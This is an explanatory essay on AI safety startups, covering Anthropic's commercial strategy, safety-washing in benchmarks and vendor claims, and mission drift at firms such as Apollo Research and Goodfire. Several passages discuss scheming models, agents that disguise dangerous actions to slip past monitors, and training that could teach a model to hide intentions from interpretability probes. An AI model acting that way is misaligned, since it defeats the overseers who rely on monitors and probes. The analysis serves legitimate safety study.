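# Commercial incentives and safety-washing in AI safety startups

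## Why people found companies to make AI safer

An AI safety startup is a young company that says it aims to reduce risks from artificial intelligence by selling a product or service. These risks range from ordinary failures, such as a chatbot leaking customer data, to people losing control of systems more capable than themselves. Universities, charities and the frontier labs (companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable AI models) do much of the research on these problems. Some people who worry about the severe risks have concluded that they can do more by founding a company with investors and paying customers. Others with the same worries think the need to earn money will spoil the work.

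### Products, buyers and legal forms

A safety startup's product depends largely on its customer. In March 2026 Lysander Mawby, who is building such a company, and Josh Landes, who runs events at the training organisation BlueDot, sorted the possible products by customer in BlueDot's *AI safety needs startups*. Frontier labs can buy evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it tends to behave, and interpretability tools, which help explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Firms that build applications on a lab's model can buy content filters and red-teaming, in which hired attackers look for ways to make the system misbehave. Businesses and governments that use AI in their own work can buy monitoring software, which records what a system does and blocks some actions as they happen. Startups can also sell audits, certificates and insurance, which reward companies for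 running safer models.

Two former Bank of America analysts founded Exona Labs, which helps insurers price AI risks, according to BlueDot Stories' *Can Insurance Make AI Systems Safer?*. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, runs a venture fund for companies that aim to make AI safer. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, he lists among its investments the AI Underwriting Company, which develops insurance standards for AI agents, and Lucid Computing, which offers cryptographic assurance of where in the world a model is running. He models the sector on cybersecurity, a $300 billion industry that lets people trust the internet enough to do business on it.

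A founder must also choose a legal form. A nonprofit can charge customers and accept tax-deductible donations, but it cannot raise money by selling equity. An ordinary company can, but its investors expect a return. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter requires its directors to weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. A commenter on *There should be more alignment-driven startups* recommends this form because investors then know in advance that returns will not be the only consideration.

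Public benefit corporation status offers weak protection. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* concedes that the form allows directors to balance public interests against shareholder value but does not make them answerable to the public. Willison (2026) points out that a public benefit corporation also doesn't have to make the yearly public filings that a US nonprofit owes the tax authority. Outsiders therefore have less information to judge whether the company has kept to its purpose.

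### The "safety company" argument

Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, is the best-known case of people entering the AI business for safety's sake. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) set out the reasoning early. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, restated it in November 2026, shortly after the company filed to sell its shares to the public. The argument has five premises:

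1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not safety-minded people take part.
2. Good safety work needs frontier models, and therefore customers and capital.
3. Commercial success buys influence over rivals and over the law.
4. The mission survives commercial pressure.
5. The gains in safety outweigh the acceleration that another strong competitor causes.

**Powerful AI is coming anyway.** This forecast has held up well. In 2023 Anthropic argued that rapid progress would probably continue, and it did. Anthropic based its argument on scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably with more training computation. Critics reply that the forecasters helped make the forecast true, since members of Anthropic's founding team had led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects the idea of inevitability altogether and argues that regulation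 shapes which technologies companies find it profitable to pursue. Amodei partly agrees, since he now wants legal limits on the speed of AI development. The premise looks solid as a claim that powerful AI will arrive, but much weaker as a claim about when.

**Safety work needs frontier models.** Anthropic argued in 2023 that the most serious dangers might appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how those methods change with scale. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology in bacteria. This supports the claim that weak models are poor stand-ins for dangerous ones, but if researchers could learn so little from the 2023 models,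 safety research was a doubtful reason for racing to build them.

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to its systems, which suggests that people can study a frontier model without running a company that trains one, if the lab agrees. Running such a company takes far more money than major AI safety grantmakers spend. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has raised $141 billion and made computing commitments of roughly $800 billion. Mawby and Landes put the yearly spending of some of the largest AI safety grantmakers at around $180 million.

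**A successful company can influence its competitors.** Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies almost always then took an interest in the practice. Matuschak had complained in *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the 2023 statement, that the company never explained why other labs would pay attention to its safety work. There is now some evidence that they do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published policies resembling Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a 2023 set of promises to match safeguards to a model's abilities. When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably.

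Anthropic's record on legislation is less clear. In 2024 it lobbied to narrow a California safety bill, SB 1047, asking legislators to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes and to drop penalties for poor precautions before any harm occurred. It never formally supported the final version, but it was friendlier to the bill than most of its rivals were. By November 2026 Amodei was proposing legislation with mandatory risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build their successors. Anthropic plainly has influence, and it has used that influence to seek both weaker and stronger rules. Karpf objects that even if Amodei's concern is sincere, the company currently winning the race should not set the pace.

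Those who argue that the safety mission survives can point to choices that cost money. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research, holding it back from the public for a time. In early 2026 the company was in open dispute with the Pentagon over the use of Claude for domestic surveillance and autonomous lethal action. Amodei says the company has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points".

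However, the promises have loosened. The 2023 version of the scaling policy committed the company to planning its finances so that it could afford a pause in training, but later versions dropped this commitment. TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026) reports that, under a February 2026 revision, Anthropic may release a model that it has itself classed as dangerous if a competitor has already released a comparably risky one. A spokeswoman said that policy had shifted toward competitiveness and that safety had gained little traction in Washington. This is close to a direct test of the premise, and the company weakened its commitments under commercial pressure.

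Anthropic has tried to use its ownership structure to protect against commercial pressure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that generally elects a majority of the board and whose members have no financial stake. The seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the protection depends heavily on the employees, who own shares. Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined in late 2025 to help specify Claude's character, acknowledged in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that his equity carried "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A reader asked why someone in that job should stand to lose a fortune by finding a model unsafe.

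In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else. A prospectus exists to warn investors, so this omission is weak evidence that Anthropic has lost its purpose. Chakravorti proposes a second document addressed to the public.

**The gains outweigh the acceleration.** Amodei admits that the Race to the Top works best for the leading company and that leading speeds up the field. In 2022 the founders said that Anthropic should stay near the state of the art without racing ahead, and some early investors took this to be a policy. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus, which it said advanced the frontier, and later releases have routinely done the same. Mowshowitz reads the share filing as a business plan that depends on recursive self-improvement, without which Anthropic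 expects to lose to its rivals. Six weeks before the filing, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all".

Defenders argue that a careful company that slows down alone hands the lead to less careful ones, which is why Amodei asks for rules that bind everybody, though he still rejects a full pause. In 2023 Anthropic promised to "sound the alarm" if safety proved insoluble. His 2026 essays are at least a partial alarm, though critics note that the company has never specified what evidence would make it stop. Amodei believes the track record shows that the strategy was right. Nobody can check this by observing a world without Anthropic, and of the five premises this one depends most on trusting the people making the argument.

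### The argument for a ten-person firm

Most safety startups will never train a frontier model. For a firm with ten employees, the premise that powerful AI is coming anyway is almost trivially true, because nothing the firm does will change the date by much. For the same reason, there is less reason to worry that the firm will speed up AI development. It can still do so by selling a tool that makes models more useful, but its founders don't have to justify adding a major competitor to the race.

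Safety startups need access to frontier models. A firm that monitors AI agents in a bank can rent the same models the bank uses, and Mawby and Landes observe that most AI deployment happens outside the labs. But a firm that wants to inspect a model's internals has to persuade the lab to grant access. Today's tools also may not work on far more capable future models. *The case for AGI safety products* calls the assumption that they will "very load-bearing".

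A small firm's greatest disadvantage is its limited influence. It cannot shame OpenAI into copying its hiring practices, and legislators will not wait for its opinion. But it can sell a safety measure. Mawby and Landes argue that once companies can buy safety measures, governments can require them, which gives a supplier some indirect influence over law.

A small startup also has a harder time keeping to its mission. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public and could survive turning down a contract. A startup with three customers may not survive losing one, so its founders will find it hard to refuse if that customer wants a product with less safety in it. Their one advantage is that they can close the company without doing much damage.

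### Whether revenue points in the right direction

Mawby and Landes open by saying that markets are terrible at pricing safety. They still make a case for companies, which they think have capital, distribution and a better source of correction than nonprofits get.

As evidence that capital is available, they cite about $190 billion of venture investment in AI in 2025 and a single $180 million round raised by Flapping Airplanes. Flapping Airplanes is an AI research lab, so its round says more about the funding available for AI than about the funding available for safety. They concede that safety products can be hard to sell, and they treat the size of the market as a hypothesis for founders to test.

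Distribution is the stronger part of the case for founding a company. Researchers have to convince an executive that a risk is real, while a company selling a product only has to get it into a budget. Proponents compare an AI request to a card payment, which passes through a shop terminal, a processor and a card network before it reaches a bank. Fraud checks at every stage work better than checks at the bank alone, and the same should hold for an AI agent whose actions pass through many services. Their historical examples include Volvo's three-point seatbelt, whose patent the company gave away, and WhatsApp's encryption. These established businesses already had customers for something else, so they are better precedents for a large company that decides to act responsibly than for a startup that sells safety from the start.

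Another reason is revenue, which Mawby and Landes call "a reality check". A nonprofit can spend years on the wrong problem as long as it keeps persuading grantmakers, while a company whose product nobody wants finds out quickly. They accept that many startups with a strong safety thesis will drift into neighbouring markets or into capabilities work, which is work on what AI systems can do rather than how safely they do it, but they say drift can be healthy when the original mission was poor.

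The main objection is that pursuing profit lets an organisation grow faster but also changes what it works on. A grantmaker may judge badly but still wants roughly what the founder wants, a better world, while a customer usually wants an immediate problem solved. On this view, nonprofit funding shifts the work slightly toward the funder's opinion and for-profit funding shifts it much further toward whatever sells, so founders should try nonprofit funding first unless their research is so expensive that only a handful of donors could pay for it and all of them have said no.

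People with experience of both charities and companies have pushed back. They say charities very often achieve nothing, because impact is hard to measure and donors review the work only once a year, whereas customers respond within days. Critics reply that customers' responses only show whether the product helps those customers, so the company gets very good at making things that sell but learns nothing about preventing a catastrophe. Defenders of the commercial approach offer evaluations as a counterexample, since even an excellent test for dangerous autonomy accomplishes nothing if no lab adopts it, and a sale proves adoption. The critics grant that profit and impact are more closely aligned in some businesses than in others, but say a lab may buy a test that measures nothing relevant to extreme risks. They also suspect that the typical failed charity simply does no good, while the typical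 safety company makes matters slightly worse. Neither side offers data on how often charities achieve nothing or safety companies do harm.

The disagreement narrows once one asks who is harmed when the product fails. A bank that buys fraud detection notices the missing money, so its decision to renew the contract is good evidence of whether the detector works. A lab that buys a test for deception in future models may see no failure for years, and the people harmed by one would mostly be outside the contract. Revenue from the test shows that someone wanted it, but the founders need another way to find out whether it works. Ralston, who invests in these companies for a living, makes a similar distinction. He expects the most serious dangers, including misaligned systems, to require public money and international cooperation as well as profit.

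### Three separate charges

Critics often treat three complaints about AI safety startups as one, though a company may deserve only one of them. The first is that the products do little for safety, which becomes safety-washing when a company exaggerates their benefits. The second is that the search for revenue leads the companies to make AI more capable. The third is that by working for AI labs, on which they may depend for fees and access, the companies can give the labs' safety claims unearned credibility.

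## Safety products that do little for safety

Safety-washing means presenting a company, product or result as doing more for safety than it does. The word is modelled on "greenwashing", which means making misleading claims about how green a company is. Adam Scholl proposed the term "safetywashing" in a 2022 post, *Safetywashing*, which begins with a two-acre butterfly preserve owned by the oil company Chevron. Scholl says Chevron spends little on the preserve and many millions on advertisements about it. A commenter remembered hearing the term among AI ethics researchers in 2018, so Scholl probably popularised it rather than coining it.

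Scholl accepted that greenwashing can be useful and sincere. Hotel signs that discourage guests from having their towels washed probably help the environment slightly, and some of the people who put them up care about it. Similarly, a filter that blocks abusive messages does some good, and the founder selling it may sincerely believe that it will help prevent a catastrophe. But selling that filter as protection against AI systems escaping human control is still safety-washing.

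"Safety-washing" has two senses. In the older one, a company overstates its safety work in its publicity, for instance by showing off a safety team that has little power. Scholl's example was a company that planned to train AI models to operate every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". In the newer sense, a company reports a gain in capabilities as a gain in safety. For example, it might train a larger model, find that it does better on a test labelled "truthfulness", and announce progress on safety.

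Fraud is narrower than safety-washing because it requires the seller to know that the claim is false. A company that works on a lesser risk and says so isn't safety-washing. Software that stops chatbots from leaking customer data is useful, even if the danger seems small compared with human extinction.

Safety-washing is hard to distinguish from honest error. Some researchers resent the term because they hear an accusation of corrupt motives, and they think honest error is the simpler explanation. Critics answer that most safety-washing involves no conscious scheme, and they compare safety researchers at AI labs to scientists at tobacco companies, who presumably also thought of themselves as honest. Honest mistakes should sometimes make a product look worse than it is, so if a company's mistakes nearly always make its product look better, its incentives are the more likely cause.

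### Capability gains reported as safety gains

The newer sense comes from Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, a paper that shares its title with Scholl's post. They wanted to know whether safety benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare models, measure anything besides capabilities. What they hoped to find was differential progress, an improvement in safety beyond what greater capabilities would have brought anyway. Their method has four steps:

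1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, which cover subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. This gives a table, *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.
3. They used principal component analysis to find the set of weights, *PC1*, that spreads the models' weighted totals furthest apart. A model's capabilities score is its row of *B* multiplied by *PC1*. This single number captured about 71% of the variation between the chat models. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58 and the far smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.
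4. They ran the same models on each safety benchmark, arranged so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation with the capabilities score. This measure compares only the order of the models. It is 100% when both lists rank them identically, around 0% when the rankings are unrelated and −100% when one list reverses the other.

Ren and colleagues found that capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with them about as strongly is hard to distinguish from another capability test. They treated correlations below 40% as low.

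| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get round refusals | −31.4% |
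| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" reports that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks it examined closely tracked models' general capabilities. A developer can raise its scores on those benchmarks by training a bigger model, without doing any safety work. On some others, more capable models did worse, so a product that improves those scores has probably added something that scale alone would not.

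A company that reports better "calibration" based on its Brier score might only have built a more accurate model. A model is well calibrated if, of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% are right. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the actual outcomes. It is the sum of a calibration error and a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

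A safety property can still matter when its benchmark scores correlate strongly with general capabilities. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better in that respect, whatever caused the improvement, but the company has no separate safety achievement to advertise. A low correlation is also not enough to make a benchmark good, since random scores would be uncorrelated with capabilities too.

Later work mostly supports the finding. Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of the same property, though more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, or wrongly refuse harmless ones, seemed to measure something separate from capability.

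The two studies differ somewhat on bias. Ren and colleagues had largely found no such problem with bias tests, but Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on the BBQ benchmark, often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. One BBQ question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly.

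The correlations can depend heavily on which score is used and how many models are tested. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. The benchmark's usual score had a correlation of 0.76 with a general knowledge test. When the score counted only how often a model recognised harmless records as harmless, the correlation was 0.16, down from 0.85 in an earlier test of only nine models. Ren and colleagues' largest correlations probably don't have this problem, but their moderate ones are less reliable because they tested only 26 chat models.

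### What a 95% detection rate leaves out

A startup is more likely to advertise a detection rate than a benchmark ranking, and even an accurate detection rate can mislead. Suppose a company sells a monitor for AI agents that catches 95% of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If a customer's agents take a million actions, of which 100 are dangerous, the monitor will catch about 95 of those but also flag about 10,000 harmless actions, so only about 1% of its alerts will concern dangerous actions.

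- The monitor catches 95 of the 100 dangerous actions and misses 5.
- It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless actions, which makes 9,999 false alarms.
- Of its 10,094 alarms, 95 are real. That is 0.94%, or about one in 106.

If an employee needs five minutes to check each alarm, the customer pays for about 840 hours of work to find 95 dangerous actions. If the monitor blocks actions automatically, it also blocks 9,999 legitimate ones. Many customers would respond by making the monitor less sensitive or ignoring it, and it would then no longer stop 95% of dangerous actions. Raising the detection rate to 99% would barely help, because fewer than 1% of alarms would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to almost 9%.

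An advertised "accuracy" would be even less informative. This monitor classifies 99.0% of actions correctly, but one that never raised an alarm would score 99.99%. R-Judge has a similar problem. Slightly more than half of its records are unsafe, and Wang and colleagues calculated that a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models they tested.

*StepShield* (2026) provides a real example similar to the invented one above. An AI model acting as a judge caught 95.4% of rogue agent behaviour and wrongly flagged 5.6% of harmless cases. Because 8.1% of the test cases were rogue, about 60% of its alarms were correct. A cruder detector caught 86% of rogue behaviour, but 91% of its alarms were false. If only one action in 10,000 were dangerous, as in the invented example, only about one in 590 alarms from even the better detector would be correct.

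The detection rate also depends on which dangers the tester included. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% covered only risks the designers had specified in advance. The five actions that the monitor misses may be the ones an agent has deliberately disguised. The paper also recommends weighting failures by how common each kind of request is. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones, but hateful requests were almost three times as common in real conversations. The model would therefore answer roughly 69 hateful requests per million conversations, compared with 11 about self-harm.

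### Products tested against their makers' claims

Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text, provides the clearest measured gap between claim and performance. It advertised the detector as 98% accurate, but the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in April 2025 that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content. In its complaint, quoted by the National Law Review, the FTC said the product "did no better than a coin toss". Workado had said it developed the detector on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but according to the FTC, the underlying model was trained to classify only academic text.

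Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The final order, which the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit dates to 28 August 2025, bars the company from advertising the detector's accuracy without competent and reliable evidence. What counts as such evidence for an AI product is still unsettled, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025). The case also shows a weakness in treating revenue as a check on whether a product works, because customers who can't recognise AI-written text themselves won't notice most of the detector's mistakes.

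The evidence on safety filters is more mixed. Lakera's *Advanced Prompt Defense for GenAI Applications* advertises a false-positive rate of 0.16% for the company's filter, Lakera Guard. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers, including Lakera Guard. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of harmful requests written as jailbreaks, the highest rate of any system tested, but it also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests written in the same style.

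That is not a like-for-like comparison. Ordinary customers seldom write messages that look like attacks, and a business may be happy to block any that do. Waibl and colleagues also used the default settings, whereas Lakera says it reaches false-positive rates as low as 0.1–0.2% by tuning the filter to each customer's data. The advertised figure may well be accurate for ordinary traffic, but it doesn't help a buyer who expects a lot of unusual messages.

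*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared five specialised filters with general-purpose models that were simply asked whether a request was harmful. On a combined score with a maximum of 1, GPT-4 reached 0.926. The best specialised product, Nvidia's NeMo, reached 0.820 and itself relied on a general model. Another, LLM Guard, caught none of the plainly harmful requests in nine of eleven categories. Customers get little extra safety from a filter that does worse than a general model asked a one-line question.

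If recognising misuse takes broad understanding, more capable models will be better at it, and the safety improvement that comes from their added capability is real. But a startup that rents such a model can't claim that improvement as its own work.

By 2026 the specialised products had partly caught up with general models. Waibl and colleagues found that the best specialised filters matched the best general models at ordinary content moderation, and that specialised filters typically ran about five times faster. They also tested detection of prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a text to hijack the model that reads it. A filter called PIGuard caught 92.1% of injections with 0.3% false positives. No general model caught more than 69.2%, although the testers had asked those models about harm rather than injection. It would therefore be wrong to dismiss all specialised filters.

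Buyers rarely have independent results like these. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) points out that makers of deepfake detectors often quote accuracy on private test sets, so nobody else can reproduce or compare the results. This source is a vendor's announcement that it ranked first on an independent leaderboard, where the top position has changed hands three times in five releases. Waibl and colleagues mention another vendor whose published index of safety filters puts its own products at the top of most categories.

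This is weak evidence about AI safety startups themselves. Workado did not claim to reduce the risks from advanced AI, and several of the filters come from large companies such as Nvidia and Meta. Testers also favour filters and detectors because they are easy to score. Comparable tests of startups that sell evaluations, interpretability tools or audits are hard to find, so the claim that their products do little for safety remains largely untested.

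### Making the charge stick

Critics of the term "safety-washing" point out that people can measure a factory's carbon emissions but don't agree on what makes AI safe. They fear that the term will be used to attack people who favour a different approach. A researcher who studies the arguments about extinction, finds them weak and works on bias in medical software instead is still making AI safer in the ordinary sense. Accusing that researcher of safety-washing would only restate a disagreement about priorities.

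The objection is right about such cases, but specific claims can still be tested. The FTC could compare 98% with 53% without a theory of AI safety. Anyone can also check whether a company's new "safety" score went up only because its model became more capable. The objection is strongest when claims concern the future, such as the claim that today's monitor will help control much more capable systems. No current test can settle that, so critics can fairly call the claim unsupported but can seldom show that it is false. Some people would like companies to say "existential safety" when they mean protection against extinction, which would at least make clear what they are promising.

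One proposed remedy is for researchers to attach an "x-risk sheet" to their papers, as some already do. This questionnaire asks how the work reduces existential risk and what evidence suggests that it does more than advance capabilities. Sceptics expect people to treat it like the ethics forms that students fill in just before a deadline. They point to the sheet for a paper on AI forecasting, in which the researchers argued that better forecasts would improve political leaders' decisions and so help humanity cope with AI. One critic, who had spent about two years on a similar forecasting project before deciding that it didn't matter for the problem, thought that researchers could make a similar argument for almost any AI paper. If so, more people would learn from the forms to talk about safety without having anything to say about it.

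Defenders reply that researchers already tell funders such stories in private, where they can adjust them to each listener. A written answer is the same for every reader, and critics can challenge it line by line, as they did with the forecasting paper. One defender would limit the requirement to papers presented as safety research or used to seek safety funding, which would remove much of the pressure on other researchers to invent a connection to safety.

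The sceptics are probably right about forms that require only a story, since a story is easy to make up. A form for companies could require information that is harder to invent: the risk the product addresses, the data used to train and test it, its false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, and how well a general model does the same task. Workado could hardly have described its training and test data truthfully and still advertised 98% accuracy on all types of text.

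## Whether revenue pulls safety companies toward capabilities

A company's safety product can work as advertised while the company gradually shifts toward making AI more capable. This is a form of mission drift, in which an organisation moves away from its founding purpose. As a charge against safety companies, drift means a change in products, customers or research that adds more to capabilities than to safety. Outsiders can look for it in what the company sells, who pays for most of it and what its researchers work on. For example, a company has drifted if it used to test models for deception and now earns most of its money writing exercises that labs use to train their models to code.

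A safety company can change its plans without moving toward capabilities. A company that replaces a weak test for deception with a better one has made a sensible change. One that leaves AI to sell payroll software has abandoned its mission but hasn't made AI more capable. Products that serve both safety and capabilities are harder to judge. For example, software that stops a model from inventing facts makes the model safer to rely on and easier to sell, and there is no common unit for comparing the two effects. People who disagree about such a product can at least establish who is buying it and for what purpose.

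### How a company gets pulled sideways

Marius Hobbhahn heads Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. Apollo began under fiscal sponsorship, with an established charity handling its money and legal affairs, and then became a public benefit corporation. Alongside its research, it now builds software to monitor and control AI coding agents. In *The case for AGI safety products*, published with the announcement, Hobbhahn defends the change of form and explains in detail how it could go wrong.

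Hobbhahn's defence depends on transfer, the degree to which what a company learns from today's customers helps make far more capable future systems safe. Future systems have to resemble present ones, and he expects they will because he thinks the first AI able to automate AI research will come from a version of current methods. The problems customers pay to solve also have to resemble the ones he worries about. Businesses will pay to stop a model from leaking private data, while Hobbhahn wants to stop a lab's internal AI from scheming. He accepts that these problems mostly don't overlap, but he thinks some tools serve both. For example, access controls that restrict a malicious employee also restrict a misaligned model.

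Monitoring is Hobbhahn's most promising candidate, but even there transfer is uncertain. A monitoring company will see many accidents, such as a coding agent deleting a customer's database by mistake, and will get good at catching them because they leave plain evidence. That skill may or may not help it catch an agent that sabotages its owner on purpose and tries to leave no evidence. Hobbhahn says nobody has yet verified the case for monitoring in practice. Where transfer is low, he considers a commercial company "an actively bad idea". He thinks almost all theoretical research is a poor fit for companies, and that most AI governance work belongs in nonprofits or in small teams inside larger organisations, where there is no pressure to make a profit.

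Hobbhahn describes three ways a company gets "pulled sideways". In one, it sells safety tests to labs, which then ask for capability tests and reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks used to train a model by scoring its attempts). These products are more profitable. Moving from tests to training environments takes little technical work, because both consist of a task and a way to score the result. Suppose a company writes 500 exercises that show whether a model can break into a computer network. A lab can run them once to learn how dangerous its model is. With almost no change to the company's code, the lab can also run them thousands of times, adjusting the model after each score, to make it better at hacking.

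A company can also start with safety monitors and find that customers will pay more to use them to analyse their AI's performance. Or it may discover that the labs are too small a market and turn to business customers, whose needs have no clear connection to the risks that worried the founders. This second change may leave the company doing little for safety, but it doesn't lead toward capabilities.

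Hobbhahn worries that founders, himself included, will talk themselves into these changes. Someone can argue that almost any choice of profit over safety serves safety in the long run. Selling training environments might help the company grow and increase its safety budget. Monitoring ordinary faults might teach it to build better monitors. He thinks both arguments are sometimes true, but that it is very hard to tell when. A founder could make self-deception harder by writing down how much safety research the new product will pay for, and by what date, so that staff and investors can check.

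He also suggests delaying the choice of legal form. A funder would pay for six months of exploration, and the money would become an investment if the work suited a company and a donation if it didn't. This would help founders who don't yet know whether anyone will buy their research, but it wouldn't reduce the pressure from a first large customer two years later.

One reader of Hobbhahn's essay argued that founders should worry less about changing direction, since many successful startups do so at least once. In this reader's view, a founder should build whatever sells, then come back a year later, with more money and a larger team, to build the safety product. This could work, but by then the company will have investors and staff who joined for the first product, and Hobbhahn warns against this sort of "safety comes later" argument. Outsiders can at least check whether the company ever releases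 the safety product.

Besides customers, founders' own beliefs may pull safety companies toward capabilities, according to one critic within the AI safety community. The critic argues that people who worry about advanced AI differ from other entrepreneurs mainly in expecting very powerful systems, and AI that speeds up research, before most of the market does. If they try to make as much money as possible, that forecast is their advantage, and the obvious way to use it is to build those technologies. The same critic thinks almost all startups are good for the world, including makers of AI art generators, and objects only to the few that bet on very powerful AI or on automating research. The explanation fits Anthropic, whose founders planned around scaling laws, but fits a company selling content filters much less well, since that business needs no unusual view of the future.

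### Goodfire and the tools it might spoil

Goodfire, an interpretability company, shows how hard it can be to distinguish drift toward capabilities from safety research. On 5 February 2026 it announced that it had raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). B Capital led the round, and other investors included Salesforce and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

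In the same month the company's chief scientist set out a research programme called "intentional design" in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Developers now train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again. Goodfire wants to see what a model is about to learn from each piece of data and to choose which parts of the lesson it keeps. The essay's example is a text in which a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes the model better at arithmetic, but it also teaches the model to talk like a pirate all the time. The method works roughly like this:

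1. Researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features, and label each one. One feature might stand for addition and another for pirate speech.
2. They calculate the gradient, which shows how the training text pushes on the model's internal activity.
3. They score each feature by how much the text would affect it. The score is the average, over the whole text, of *a* × (*d* · *g*), where *a* is how active the feature is, *d* is its direction inside the model and *g* is the gradient.
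4. They let training change the features they want, such as arithmetic, and block the rest.

The last step is hard because if researchers simply delete the pirate direction from the gradient, the model learns pirate speech another way. Goodfire says other algorithms avoid this problem, though so far its techniques shape only fairly simple behaviour.

An early application reduces hallucinations, the false statements that models invent. It uses a probe, a small detector that reads a model's internal activity, to score the model's answers during training and reward it for avoiding hallucinations. Critics objected that training a model against an interpretability tool can make the tool unreliable. Suppose the probe flags 100 invented facts in 10,000 answers before training and 10 afterwards. The count would fall to 10 whether the model stopped inventing the other 90 or learned to represent them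 in a form the probe can't detect.

People can catch invented facts by looking up the answers, but interpretability may be the only way to detect a model that hides its intentions. Some researchers therefore want to keep interpretability out of training and use it only to test the finished model. If labs bought Goodfire's technique because it made their models more reliable, and its use stopped interpretability tools from exposing a deceptive model, the company would be increasing capabilities while reducing safety.

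One reader of BlueDot's essay on safety startups objected more broadly that hallucinations and other failures play an important part in slowing AI, and that fixing them lets labs race harder. The reply was that labs race for money and national security, and would with or without alignment research. That may be true of their motives, but more reliable models also earn them more money.

Other researchers defended the work. Several safety groups had already studied training on model internals, and one interpretability researcher argued that all training rewards some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour. A model's internals may show what its answers don't, such as whether it behaved well only because it knew it was being watched. The researcher also doubted that there was much of a final check to protect yet, since no existing lie detector for AI models seemed trustworthy. On this view, researchers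 need to find out which training methods break which interpretability tools. They can probably train a new probe afterwards if the original stays fixed during training, but updating it as the model changes may teach the model to be unreadable by any probe.

Goodfire reports that its probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model after billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of training. The probe read a frozen copy of the model, so the model in training could not improve its score just by rearranging its own internal activity. This answers the simplest version of the objection. It is much weaker evidence about deception, where a model might benefit more from being unreadable and researchers would find it harder to check whether the probe was right.

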